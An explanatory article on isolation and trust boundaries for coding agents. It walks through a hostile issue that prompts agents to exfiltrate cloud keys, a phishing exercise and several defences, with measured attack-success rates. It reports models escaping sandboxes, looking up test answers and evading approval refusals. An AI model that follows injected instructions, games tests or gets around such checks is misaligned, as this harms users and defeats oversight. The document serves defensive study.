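# Isolation and trust boundaries for autonomous AI agents that process untrusted input

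## How does an autonomous agent differ from a chatbot as a security problem?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside ordinary software, which carries out the actions the model requests. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI work this way on a developer's computer, where they read and edit files, run commands and call outside services. To do this work, they have to read untrusted input, meaning any content that someone other than the operator could have written or altered, such as bug reports, web pages and other people's code. Some of that text contains instructions aimed at the agent, and models sometimes follow them.

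One response is to train models to ignore such instructions. Another is to use isolation and trust boundaries to limit what the agent can do when it follows them anyway. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system, or the hypervisor that runs a virtual machine, limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. The host is the machine and user account outside any sandbox, where the developer installed the agent. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, and where some mechanism must enforce a check.

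A plain chatbot needs much less of this. As Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* notes, a model without tools can only respond with text.

### The agent loop

The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the actions and returns the results. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one full cycle of this process in Codex CLI.

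The harness first assembles the context: the vendor's instructions, a list of available tools, any standing instructions from the user, a note on the working directory, and the request itself. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

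The model never accesses the disk or the network itself. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) represent its output as a tool *t* with arguments **a** and point out that the harness performs every effect, which makes the harness a natural place for controls. Earlier input also stays in the agent's context. In Codex, each new prompt contains the previous one as an exact prefix, so a paragraph that the agent read at its third step is still in the context at its thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation.

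### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of, or in addition to, its operator's. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the AI system but writes something that the system will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve it.

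Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command. But a language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it computes with), and nothing in how it predicts the next token distinguishes the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely preventable in the way SQL injection is.

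Vendors label the parts of the sequence. Codex gives every item in its initial prompt a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Tool output usually has its own label, and vendors intend the model to treat it as information, not instructions. But the labels are tokens in the same stream. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on the internal activations of several models to measure which role a model assigns to a passage. They found that style outweighed the label, so text that sounds like a user's request registers as one even when it is labeled as tool output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. Labels lower the chance that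 a model will follow instructions in tool output, but that chance still varies a great deal with the model and the attack.

### The confused deputy

An injected instruction does little damage unless it reaches a program with some power to misuse. Computer security has called this the confused deputy problem since the 1980s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a system directory, where the operating system allowed it to write. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

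The user needed no right of their own to write to the billing file. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, without being able to specify which one to use for each file. He favoured capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and use another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

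Coding agents recreate this arrangement. As Bouras and colleagues put it, the harness has the user's privileges. The model chooses the names of the resources those privileges act on, and its choice depends on everything in the context, including text from people with no privileges. An agent is also harder to fix than Hardy's compiler, which had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model has no separate code for the developer's instructions and a stranger's. For this reason, David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He expects no complete fix, so he recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack.

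### One hostile issue, two readers

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on a laptop to fix a failing test. The agent has a shell, file tools, a code runner that executes short programs the model writes, one plugin, a local database server and a connection to a remote issue tracker. A key to the company's cloud account is in the developer's home directory. Someone has filed an issue about the test that contains a plausible description of the bug and an instruction for any AI agent to find cloud credentials and send them to an outside address.

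The laptop in this example is ordinary. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, written for the security vendor Pillar Security, observe that coding agents run where source code, login keys and cloud tokens often sit close together. Hostile issues like the one in the example do occur, but they are rare. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments on the code-hosting site GitHub for text that the site does not display but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 39 were in issues, and 19 tried to steal secrets. In 24 cases the text addressed a specific agent that the project ran, for example to sort incoming issues. The rest addressed any coding agent that read the item, as in the example. The count leaves out attacks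 in visible text, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

Now let the developer paste the issue's raw text into a plain chatbot and ask what is wrong with the test. The context holds the question and the issue. If the injection works, the attacker gets a misleading answer: a false diagnosis, perhaps, or advice to run a harmful command. The model has no access to the key and cannot send anything anywhere, so the exchange ends with words on a screen, and any further harm depends on the developer's believing them. (Many chat products are no longer plain in this sense. Anthropic's claude.ai also runs code, but according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) it does so in a temporary container on the company's servers, with no access to the user's files.)

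The agent's model emits a call to the issue tracker, the harness runs it, and the issue's text enters the context. At this point the attacker has only put text in front of a model, as with the chatbot. But if the model follows the hostile instruction in that text, its next tool call requests the file that holds the cloud key, and the harness opens the file under the developer's account. The operating system allows this because the account has permission to read the file. The attacker has now gained a read with the developer's privileges, although the key has only entered the context. One more tool call can send it out, through a network command in the shell or a comment on a public issue. The attacker can then use the key from any machine, whether or not the agent is still running.

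The agent may then go back to the failing test, fix it and report success. Every permission check has passed, because each request came from the developer's own software. Anthropic likewise observes that after such a theft its logs show a successful, authorised call.

Nakibly and Babo cite earlier demonstrations in which coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, running in GitHub's automation service, leaked credentials after reading pull request titles and issue comments. An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything. Bouras and colleagues describe a poisoned test output that leads an agent to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file with one the attacker knows. A developer who accepts the change installs a back door, even though the agent has read no secret and contacted no outside address.

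### What each component adds

How much an attacker gains depends on what the developer has connected to the agent, including plugins and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. A plugin is third-party code or instructions that a user loads into an agent. In Claude Code, it can bundle skills (written instructions for the model), hooks (handlers, often shell commands, that run automatically at fixed moments) and tool servers. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through it. The MCP specification covers servers that the client launches as a subprocess on the same machine and servers that it reaches over the web. Its documents use "host" to mean the AI application, not the machine it runs on.

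| Component | What it adds | Which process runs it | Permissions by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Any command the developer could type | A child process of the harness | The developer's account |
| File tools | Reading and editing files | Usually the harness itself | The developer's account |
| Code runner | Programs the model writes on the spot | An interpreter that the harness starts; in hosted products, a container on the vendor's servers | The developer's account; in hosted products, only the container's |
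| Plugin | New instructions, and code that can run without a tool call | The harness, and processes it starts | The developer's account |
| Local MCP server | Database queries, in the example | A separate process that the harness starts | The developer's account, plus the server's own database login |
| Remote MCP server | Reading and writing issues, in the example | A process on the operator's machines | None on the laptop; in the tracker, whatever the developer's token allows |
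| Persistent memory | Notes carried over from earlier sessions | None; the harness loads the files into the context | None of its own |

The last column gives what the operating system or remote service would allow. Harnesses usually add permission prompts, and some sandbox part of what the table lists, often a small part. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. Anthropic's glossary likewise defines sandboxing in Claude Code as isolation for the shell tool. A local MCP server in such a setup keeps whatever access it had, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers may have direct access to the user's system.

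Memory doesn't run anything, but it can carry an attacker's instruction from one session to the next. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of every session, and Anthropic warns that an injection in such a file comes back each time the agent starts. The model could keep receiving the hostile issue's instruction after the issue was closed.

### Three sources of harm

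Anthropic divides the risks from agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Users may deliberately direct an agent to do harm, or carelessly have it run a destructive command they do not understand. Models take harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. External attackers work through the tools, files and networks that the agent uses, by prompt injection or by conventional attacks on the software around the model.

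Real incidents can fall into more than one of these categories. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt that contained a buried instruction to read cloud credentials and send them out. The employee was careless, and the prompt's author played the part of an outside attacker. Defences that compare the agent's actions with the user's request had no mismatch to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction.

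From here on, the discussion is mainly about outside attackers, chiefly what Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, calls a malicious content provider, someone who controls only some data that the agent might read. Limiting what an agent can reach also helps against the other two sources, since a key that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause. But attackers are harder to defend against because they can study a system before they write to it. Nine of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, details that appear only in the project's own workflow files.

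## How far can training, filters and human approval stop injected instructions?

The attack can be recognised at several points between the hostile issue and the stolen cloud key. The model may ignore the instruction when it reads the issue. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as safe and suspicious, may flag the issue before the model sees it. An approval gate, which asks a second model or a person before an action runs, may stop the network command that would send the key out. These defences all rely on judgement, so each sometimes fails. Measured failure rates range from zero to 96%, depending mostly on how the instruction reaches the model and how many tries the attacker gets.

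### Training the model to ignore injected text

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes injections for them to resist. The training also has to preserve the models' ability to do legitimate tasks, since a model that ignored everything in a bug report could not use its description of the bug.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-Red supplies both the test and the training, so the result mainly measures resistance to a familiar kind of attack. The security firm Gray Swan ran a harder test with 1,810 attacks from its own collection, which aimed to steal data, destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. It estimated an average 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts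 at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan had gathered these attacks by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so their writers were presumably working against older models. An attacker who tuned the text to Astra might do better.

Anthropic's recent models have lower published rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two vendors may not have used the same attacks or safeguards, so the gap between 2.0% and 8.5% is weak evidence about which model is safer. Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an agent might meet, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The later Claude Opus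 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is also vulnerable. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on it during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes the benchmark as the only known one to attack the model successfully, which suggests that the model is hard to attack and that other benchmarks missed attacks that work against it.

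The same model can be much safer in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The agent in the running example is also a coding agent, but it reads a public issue tracker and has a plugin and two MCP servers, so the result from the constrained environment may not apply to it.

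### Why one attempt tells little about a hundred

Attackers who could keep trying succeeded more often on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the text in response to earlier failures.

If attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1%, this is about 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. The measured 5–6% is lower, but "about 0.1%" is rounded, and a true rate of 0.055% would explain the whole difference. Results for older models depart from independence more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts,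 and VentureBeat gives them for Opus 4.6 with the graphical interface.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38% after 10; 99% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% after 200 | VentureBeat |
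| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% after 100 | Anthropic |

One likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If each attempt has a 1.25% chance of success in 8% of a benchmark's scenarios and no chance in the other 92%, the average single-attempt success rate is 0.1%. After 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker has succeeded in 5.7% of scenarios. After 1,000, the figure is 8%, whereas a formula that assumes independent attempts at the average rate predicts 63%. More attempts help only in scenarios that have a weakness. Attempts on the same scenario also aren't independent, since a model that ignores one version of a text will probably ignore a light rewording of it.

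But an attacker who learns from failures makes later attempts better than the first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence is safe against someone who knows it is there.

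An attacker can make the failed attempts away from the victim's machine, by paying for access to the same model and testing privately, then file only the version that worked. The first hostile issue that the developer's agent reads may therefore be the attacker's hundredth attempt. A text that works once will often work again, including in other projects.

The risk is much lower for an agent that nobody has singled out. Nakibly and Babo counted one hidden attack per 3.3 million GitHub items. At that rate, an agent reading 1,000 items a day would meet one about every nine years, and if 0.1% of attacks succeed, they pose little risk to its owner. But a vendor with a million such agents would see about 300 attacks a day across them, and one would succeed roughly every three days.

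### Classifiers on inputs and tool results

A classifier can inspect text before the agent's model reads it. In Claude Code and Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can check what a tool returns before it enters the context. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do this check because it doesn't have to handle the agent's reasoning. Anthropic accepts the added delay because a successful theft leaves no sign of trouble in the logs. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, likewise scans project files for injections, according to the company's *Security*.

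This kind of inspection fills a gap left by ordinary software checks. A company can audit the program that connects its agent to GitHub and find no malware, yet the program can still pass the model a poisoned project description written by a stranger.

Honest issues also contain instructions, which makes the classifier's task difficult. A bug report may ask the reader to set a variable, run a script or look at a configuration file. The hostile issue in the example contains a plausible bug description and one extra request, and a classifier strict enough to catch every such request would also hold back many genuine reports. The Opus 4.6 results give some idea of how much safeguards help in a hard setting. With safeguards on, the attack success rate after 200 attempts through the graphical interface fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not.

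### A second model as approver

An approval gate checks the proposed action instead of the text that prompted it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model-based classifier decides whether a command may run without asking the user. Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of benign commands, or one in 250, and lets through about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for.

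Multiplying these rates may understate the risk. If an injection succeeds against the agent 0.1% of the time and the approver misses 17% of the resulting actions, about one attack in 6,000 gets through. But the 17% comes from agents that overstepped without an attacker trying to make the action look innocent. The agent and approver models may also share weaknesses, particularly if one company trained both, and text that persuades the agent may persuade the approver if the approver reads it. Anthropic itself treats auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

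OpenAI's Codex has a similar gate, Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. When it refuses a command, the agent is told not to try anything substantially similar. OpenAI tested whether agents comply by starting each trial just after a refusal. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of trials. It mostly retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of trials it exploited gaps in a deliberately weak configuration of the gate. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. Retries matter for injection because an approver that misses some fraction of the actions it should block is more likely to let one through if the agent can keep rephrasing its request.

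Hermes Agent compares each shell command with a list of dangerous patterns, a method with well-known gaps. By default, it sends any matching command to a second model, which approves low-risk commands, blocks clearly dangerous ones and passes uncertain cases to the user. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, the command does not run. Scheduled jobs block flagged commands by default because no user is available to approve them. Hermes Agent skips all these checks when its commands run in a container, because Nous Research then treats the container as the security boundary.

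### Asking the user

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running a shell command or using the network. In the running example, an agent under that rule would read the cloud key through its file tool without asking. The developer could intervene only when prompted to approve the command that sends the key out, and that might be the thirtieth prompt of the afternoon.

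Users approved about 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve most of it, and the data don't measure how many approvals were mistakes. The stronger evidence of careless approval is Anthropic's observation that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had replaced step-by-step checks with general supervision. That works only if the user notices when the agent goes off course, and there is little time to notice a theft that takes only two steps.

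One remedy is to ask for approval less often. When Anthropic ran Claude Code's shell commands in a sandbox, mostly without interruption, the number of approval prompts fell by 84%. With that reduction, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight, and could reasonably be expected to read them. Isolation makes human approval work better here because the remaining prompts concern actions that would cross the sandbox's limits.

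Another remedy is to let users approve a kind of command permanently, which saves time but makes approval a weaker safeguard. In Hermes Agent, choosing "always" stores the command's pattern, and the agent runs matching commands in every later session without asking. Nous Research also provides a tool that reviews past approvals and suggests new permanent ones. It never suggests recursive deletion or changes to credentials, however often the user has approved them. This is sensible, because a long record of approvals may only mean that the user stopped reading the requests.

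Approval also requires someone who can understand the request. Developers can usually read a shell command, but many users of Claude Cowork, which Anthropic built for general office work, cannot. Anthropic prefers a fixed boundary for these users because it needs no expert decision.

In some designs, the model itself decides when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that lists the actions needing approval, such as certain messages and purchases. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. It cut the share of tasks with a harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's rate of data exfiltration went from 4.3% to 4.5%. Such a policy is also a poor defence against injection, because an injected instruction acts on the same model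 that decides when to ask.

### When the user supplies the hostile prompt

All of these defences assume that the user's own request is legitimate. That assumption failed in Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026. The prompt that the employee pasted into Claude Code was mostly routine set-up steps, but it also included an instruction to steal cloud credentials. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times.

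That is a failure rate of 96%, compared with 17.8% for single injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface. The defences failed mainly because the instruction came from the user. Training teaches a model to distrust instructions in tool output and follow those of its user, so it gave the model a reason to comply. Classifiers that look for departures from the user's request had none to detect, and each step looked ordinary because developers' scripts routinely read credentials and send data to servers. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

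The 24 successes all came from one prompt, so they show how reliably a working prompt can succeed, not how often employees would fall for such a message. Even so, better scores against injection may do little here, because phishing gets the user to submit the attacker's instructions, and refusing a user's harmful request is a separate skill from resisting a stranger's instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, despite its resistance to injected text, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the same set of tests, which Anthropic ran without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

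In this case only limits on the environment would have helped, either by blocking the outgoing connection or by running the agent in a sandbox where it couldn't reach the credentials file. When the researchers later shared the working prompt on the company's internal chat, a colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read that chat. The team added a marker string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

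### How much these layers are worth

Training and filters are still worthwhile, and they have improved fast. On Gray Swan's tests, the attack success rate after 100 attempts fell from 63% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5–6% for Opus 4.7. The two tests may have differed in detail, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. These layers stop most crude and untargeted attacks, and they also work where a sandbox cannot. For example, a sandbox cannot stop an agent that must write to an issue tracker from misusing that permission, because telling a useful comment from one that contains a secret requires judgement. For a developer with little worth stealing, a well-trained model and an occasional approval prompt may be enough.

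David C doubts, in the article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the remaining failures can ever reach zero. OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the Decoder article that reports Opus 5's perfect browser score. The measurements do not contradict either view, because a finite number of failed attacks cannot rule out one that works.

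Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how much damage a failure can do. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and its blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with its access. Better models have lowered the likelihood, but people have responded by giving agents more access, which raises the potential damage. An attacker who expects to succeed once in a thousand attempts may still find a company's cloud account worth the effort, particularly when each attempt only requires writing an issue. The developer can't do much about that success rate, but can decide whether the agent has access to the account's key.

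## Where should the trust boundaries of an agent lie?

Keeping the cloud key from the agent requires a check that still works after an attacker has manipulated the model. A coding agent has several places for such a check, but many of the checks that vendors put there would fail. Tracing the data through the running example shows which ones would work.

### Five crossings in the running example

| Crossing | What is untrusted | What enforces a limit | Does the limit depend on a model? |
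|---|---|---|---|
| Outside content to context | The issue, but also test output, database rows and other people's code | Role labels, training, classifiers | Yes |
| Model output to executor | The tool name and its arguments | Rules in the harness, approval gates | A fixed rule does not; a second model as approver does |
| Agent process to operating system | Every request from the harness and the programs it starts | The kernel (the core of the operating system), through account permissions and any sandbox | No |
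| Sandbox to network | The destination and content of outgoing data | A proxy or firewall outside the sandbox, if there is one | No |
| Agent-written files to host programs | Every file the agent has changed | Usually only the developer's review | No, but it depends on a person |

No firm limit stops the issue's text from entering the agent's context. The harness could decline to fetch issues written by strangers, but then the agent could not do its job. Text can also get in by less obvious routes. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) cites a published flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent whose harness copied the working directory's name into the system prompt. Whoever named the directory could therefore add text to the agent's most trusted instructions.

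Next, the harness receives the model's tool call. If the call goes to a file tool, the harness can compare the path with a fixed rule, such as "only files in the project". Shell commands are harder to check, because many different commands can read the same file. The kernel's check is simpler, because whichever command the model chose, some program eventually makes a system call to open the key file, and the kernel checks the file's permissions. But account permissions only separate the developer from other users of the laptop, and the agent runs as the developer, so the kernel allows the read.

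The network crossing may have no check at all. Without a sandbox, the agent's programs can connect to anything the developer's programs can. The file crossing is easy to overlook because it happens after the agent has finished. When the developer runs the repaired test or opens the project in an editor, a program outside any sandbox acts on what the agent wrote.

The kernel and a network proxy can both stop data theft, regardless of what the model has read. But on a laptop with default settings, the kernel allows the theft and there is no proxy.

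### Where published maps put the model

Security engineers call the components whose failure would defeat a system's security its trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small. Dehghantanha puts four things in an agent's trusted computing base:

- the model's weights and system prompt
- the machinery that runs tools, including sandboxes and the code that validates tool calls
- the storage and issuing of credentials
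- the pipeline and stores that hold an organisation's private documents for the agent to search

User input, outside content and the output of plugins and tools lie outside it.

The same survey also treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation. This is consistent with including the model if the two positions concern different failures. Someone who tampers with the weights or the system prompt affects every session, while someone who writes an issue affects only the sessions that read it. Designers can still choose how much depends on the model. If they keep the key out of the agent's reach, the key's safety no longer depends on the model.

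The survey's treatment of plugins also needs qualifying, because a plugin's code is often inside the trusted computing base, even though its output may be outside it. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, plugins for Hermes Agent load into the agent's process and can read the same credentials as the code that Nous Research ships.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer for agents and divides the agent and its surroundings into three domains. The input world is untrusted by default, the agent core is protected, and the output world should be auditable and have only the privileges it needs. Every passage between domains requires a check. The input world includes the user's instructions, which most designs trust. That choice fits Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which an employee pasted in the attacker's prompt. The model sits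 in the protected core, but text that gets past the input checks can still manipulate it, so security depends heavily on the output checks.

Zou and colleagues want those checks to run outside the agent's process. They criticise existing governance tools, such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for running in the same process as the agents they govern. Such a tool can inspect a call's arguments but cannot control what the called program does next, including which other programs it starts.

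### Flaws in the code that does the checking

Zhang and colleagues based their map on the source code of OpenClaw, a working harness. They found five boundaries where outside data meets a privileged operation. Four roughly match the first four crossings in the table: text entering the prompt or memory, arguments reaching something that executes them, actions reaching files and other resources, and data going out through requests or logs. The fifth is between a caller and the agent, where the harness must check whether the caller may give the agent orders. Their map has no separate boundary for files that other programs later act on.

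The researchers started from all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw had published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day. They kept the 446 for which they could recover vulnerable JavaScript or TypeScript code, including 12 of critical severity and 134 of high severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which the harness carries out a request from someone not authorised to make it. Another 31 concerned path traversal, where a file path leads outside the permitted folder, and 30 concerned command injection.

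All the advisories come from one product, and products that are closely examined collect more advisories than neglected ones, so the counts are weak evidence about other agents. They do show how often the checks inside a harness can be wrong. OpenClaw's components also all run with the user's full privileges, so no internal boundary contains a mistake in any of them.

Scanning tools offer limited help. The researchers tested two widely used scanners on 217 advisories published after they had finished writing their own detection rules for agents. Semgrep found 21.7% of the flaws and CodeQL found 13.8%. Adding the researchers' rules raised those figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. The count was generous, because any warning in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection. On OpenClaw's code as of June 2026, each extended scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings. A reviewer checked 25 from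 each scanner, and only three of each 25 matched the flaw they described, a precision of 12%.

The caller boundary hardly matters unless people other than the developer can give the agent orders, as they could if the developer connected it to a team's chat channel. For such channels, Nous Research requires a list of permitted callers and treats everyone on the list as equally trusted. A team that wants to give some members fewer rights has to run a separate agent for them.

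### Is the operating system the only boundary?

Nous Research holds that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." It considers approval gates, pattern scanners and lists of allowed tools useful heuristics, but says they do not contain such a model.

An attacker who writes an issue can influence the model's commands, so a filter in the harness checks text that the attacker helped to shape. The attacker can keep changing the issue until a command gets through. A list of forbidden commands cannot prevent this, because the shell is a full programming language with endless ways to express the same action. The OpenClaw advisories give this some support, since sixteen of them concerned a list of forbidden items that lacked an entry. Even the agent-specific rules found at most half of these, because an incomplete list looks the same in code as a complete one.

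Nous Research applies the same reasoning to vulnerability reports. Under its policy, neither a successful prompt injection nor a bypass of the approval gate is a vulnerability in itself. A report qualifies if, for example, the attacker escapes from an isolation mode that Hermes Agent claims to provide. By default, Hermes Agent runs commands directly on the host. If the agent in the running example were Hermes Agent with that setting, the theft of the cloud key through the shell would not qualify, because the developer has implicitly granted the agent access to whatever their account can reach. For agents that read outside content, Nous Research supports only isolation of the whole process, so a developer who installs Hermes Agent with its default settings and points it at a public issue tracker is outside the supported configuration.

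Anthropic prefers overlapping defences and expects the model layer to make up for missing limits on the environment. On this view, a filter is also a boundary, though a weaker one. One point in its favour is that operating systems have flaws too, so no boundary is absolute. Another is that an operating system can control access to files and connections but cannot check what the content means. Zou and colleagues point out that an injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data that breaks no system rule. The same is true of an issue comment that contains a secret.

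The strict argument would also rule out the kernel's checks, because kernels also check attacker-influenced strings. The path that a program asks to open may come directly from the hostile issue. The kernel's check is stronger because it resolves the path to a particular file and applies a fixed rule, and because ordinary programs have no other way to open the file. A file tool in the harness can also resolve a path and apply a fixed rule, so it is more than a heuristic, but the shell or a plugin can reach the same file without using the tool. The tool also relies on the harness's own code being correct. In OpenClaw, besides the path traversal flaws, 15 advisories involved symbolic links, which are file entries that point to another location.

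A more useful test is whether the developer can state in advance what the agent cannot reach, whatever the model outputs. The developer can do this with a sound sandbox that does not contain the key, but not with a filter that stops 99% of thefts. Such a filter is still worth having, and may be the best protection available to a developer without a sandbox.

### Two rules for judging exposure

Two rules help decide whether an agent needs such a boundary. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He advises against combining all three in one agent because an attacker can use them to steal data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input,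 it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, Meta calls for supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

The agent in the example has all three parts of Willison's trifecta, because the key, source code and database are private, the issue is untrusted, and data can leave through both the shell and the tracker. It also breaks Meta's rule. The developer cannot remove the untrusted input without giving up on the issue, so they must remove something else. Cutting off outside communication is enough to break the trifecta, but it does not satisfy Meta's rule, because editing code also changes state and a coding agent that cannot edit code is of little use. To satisfy Meta's rule, the developer would have to remove the sensitive access instead, which means no cloud key, no production data and arguably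 no private source code.

Both rules are quick to apply, and both would flag the theft of the key. But swapping the signing key, as in the attack Bouras and colleagues describe, requires neither a stolen secret nor an outgoing message. The trifecta is about data theft, so it doesn't cover this attack. Meta's rule covers it only if the developer counts the repository as a sensitive system.

Meta's rule applies within a single session, which leaves another gap. The agent might read the hostile issue in the morning, with no secrets available, save a note about it to memory, and load that note in the afternoon in a session that has the key. Each session may appear to satisfy the rule unless someone has tracked where the note came from.

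Developers can also easily overlook some of an agent's abilities. A developer who runs the shell in a sandbox without network access may conclude that the agent can no longer send data out, even though the harness still has its own connection to the issue tracker. A sandbox can also leave all three ingredients of the lethal trifecta in place. Willison (2026) used the lethal-trifecta tag for an attack in which Claude Cowork, despite its restricted network access, uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account through a permitted address.

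### Checks that run too late

When a trust boundary takes effect also matters. When a developer opens a project folder in Claude Code, the harness prompts the developer to confirm whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the developer had answered.

The most direct case involved an automatic Claude Code hook, which a project can define in its settings file. Claude Code read that file at start-up, before asking whether the developer trusted the project, so a stranger's hook could run as soon as the developer opened the project. In the running example, this could happen when the developer downloads a contributor's branch to reproduce the failing test. The model played no part in the attack, so training it to resist injections would not have helped.

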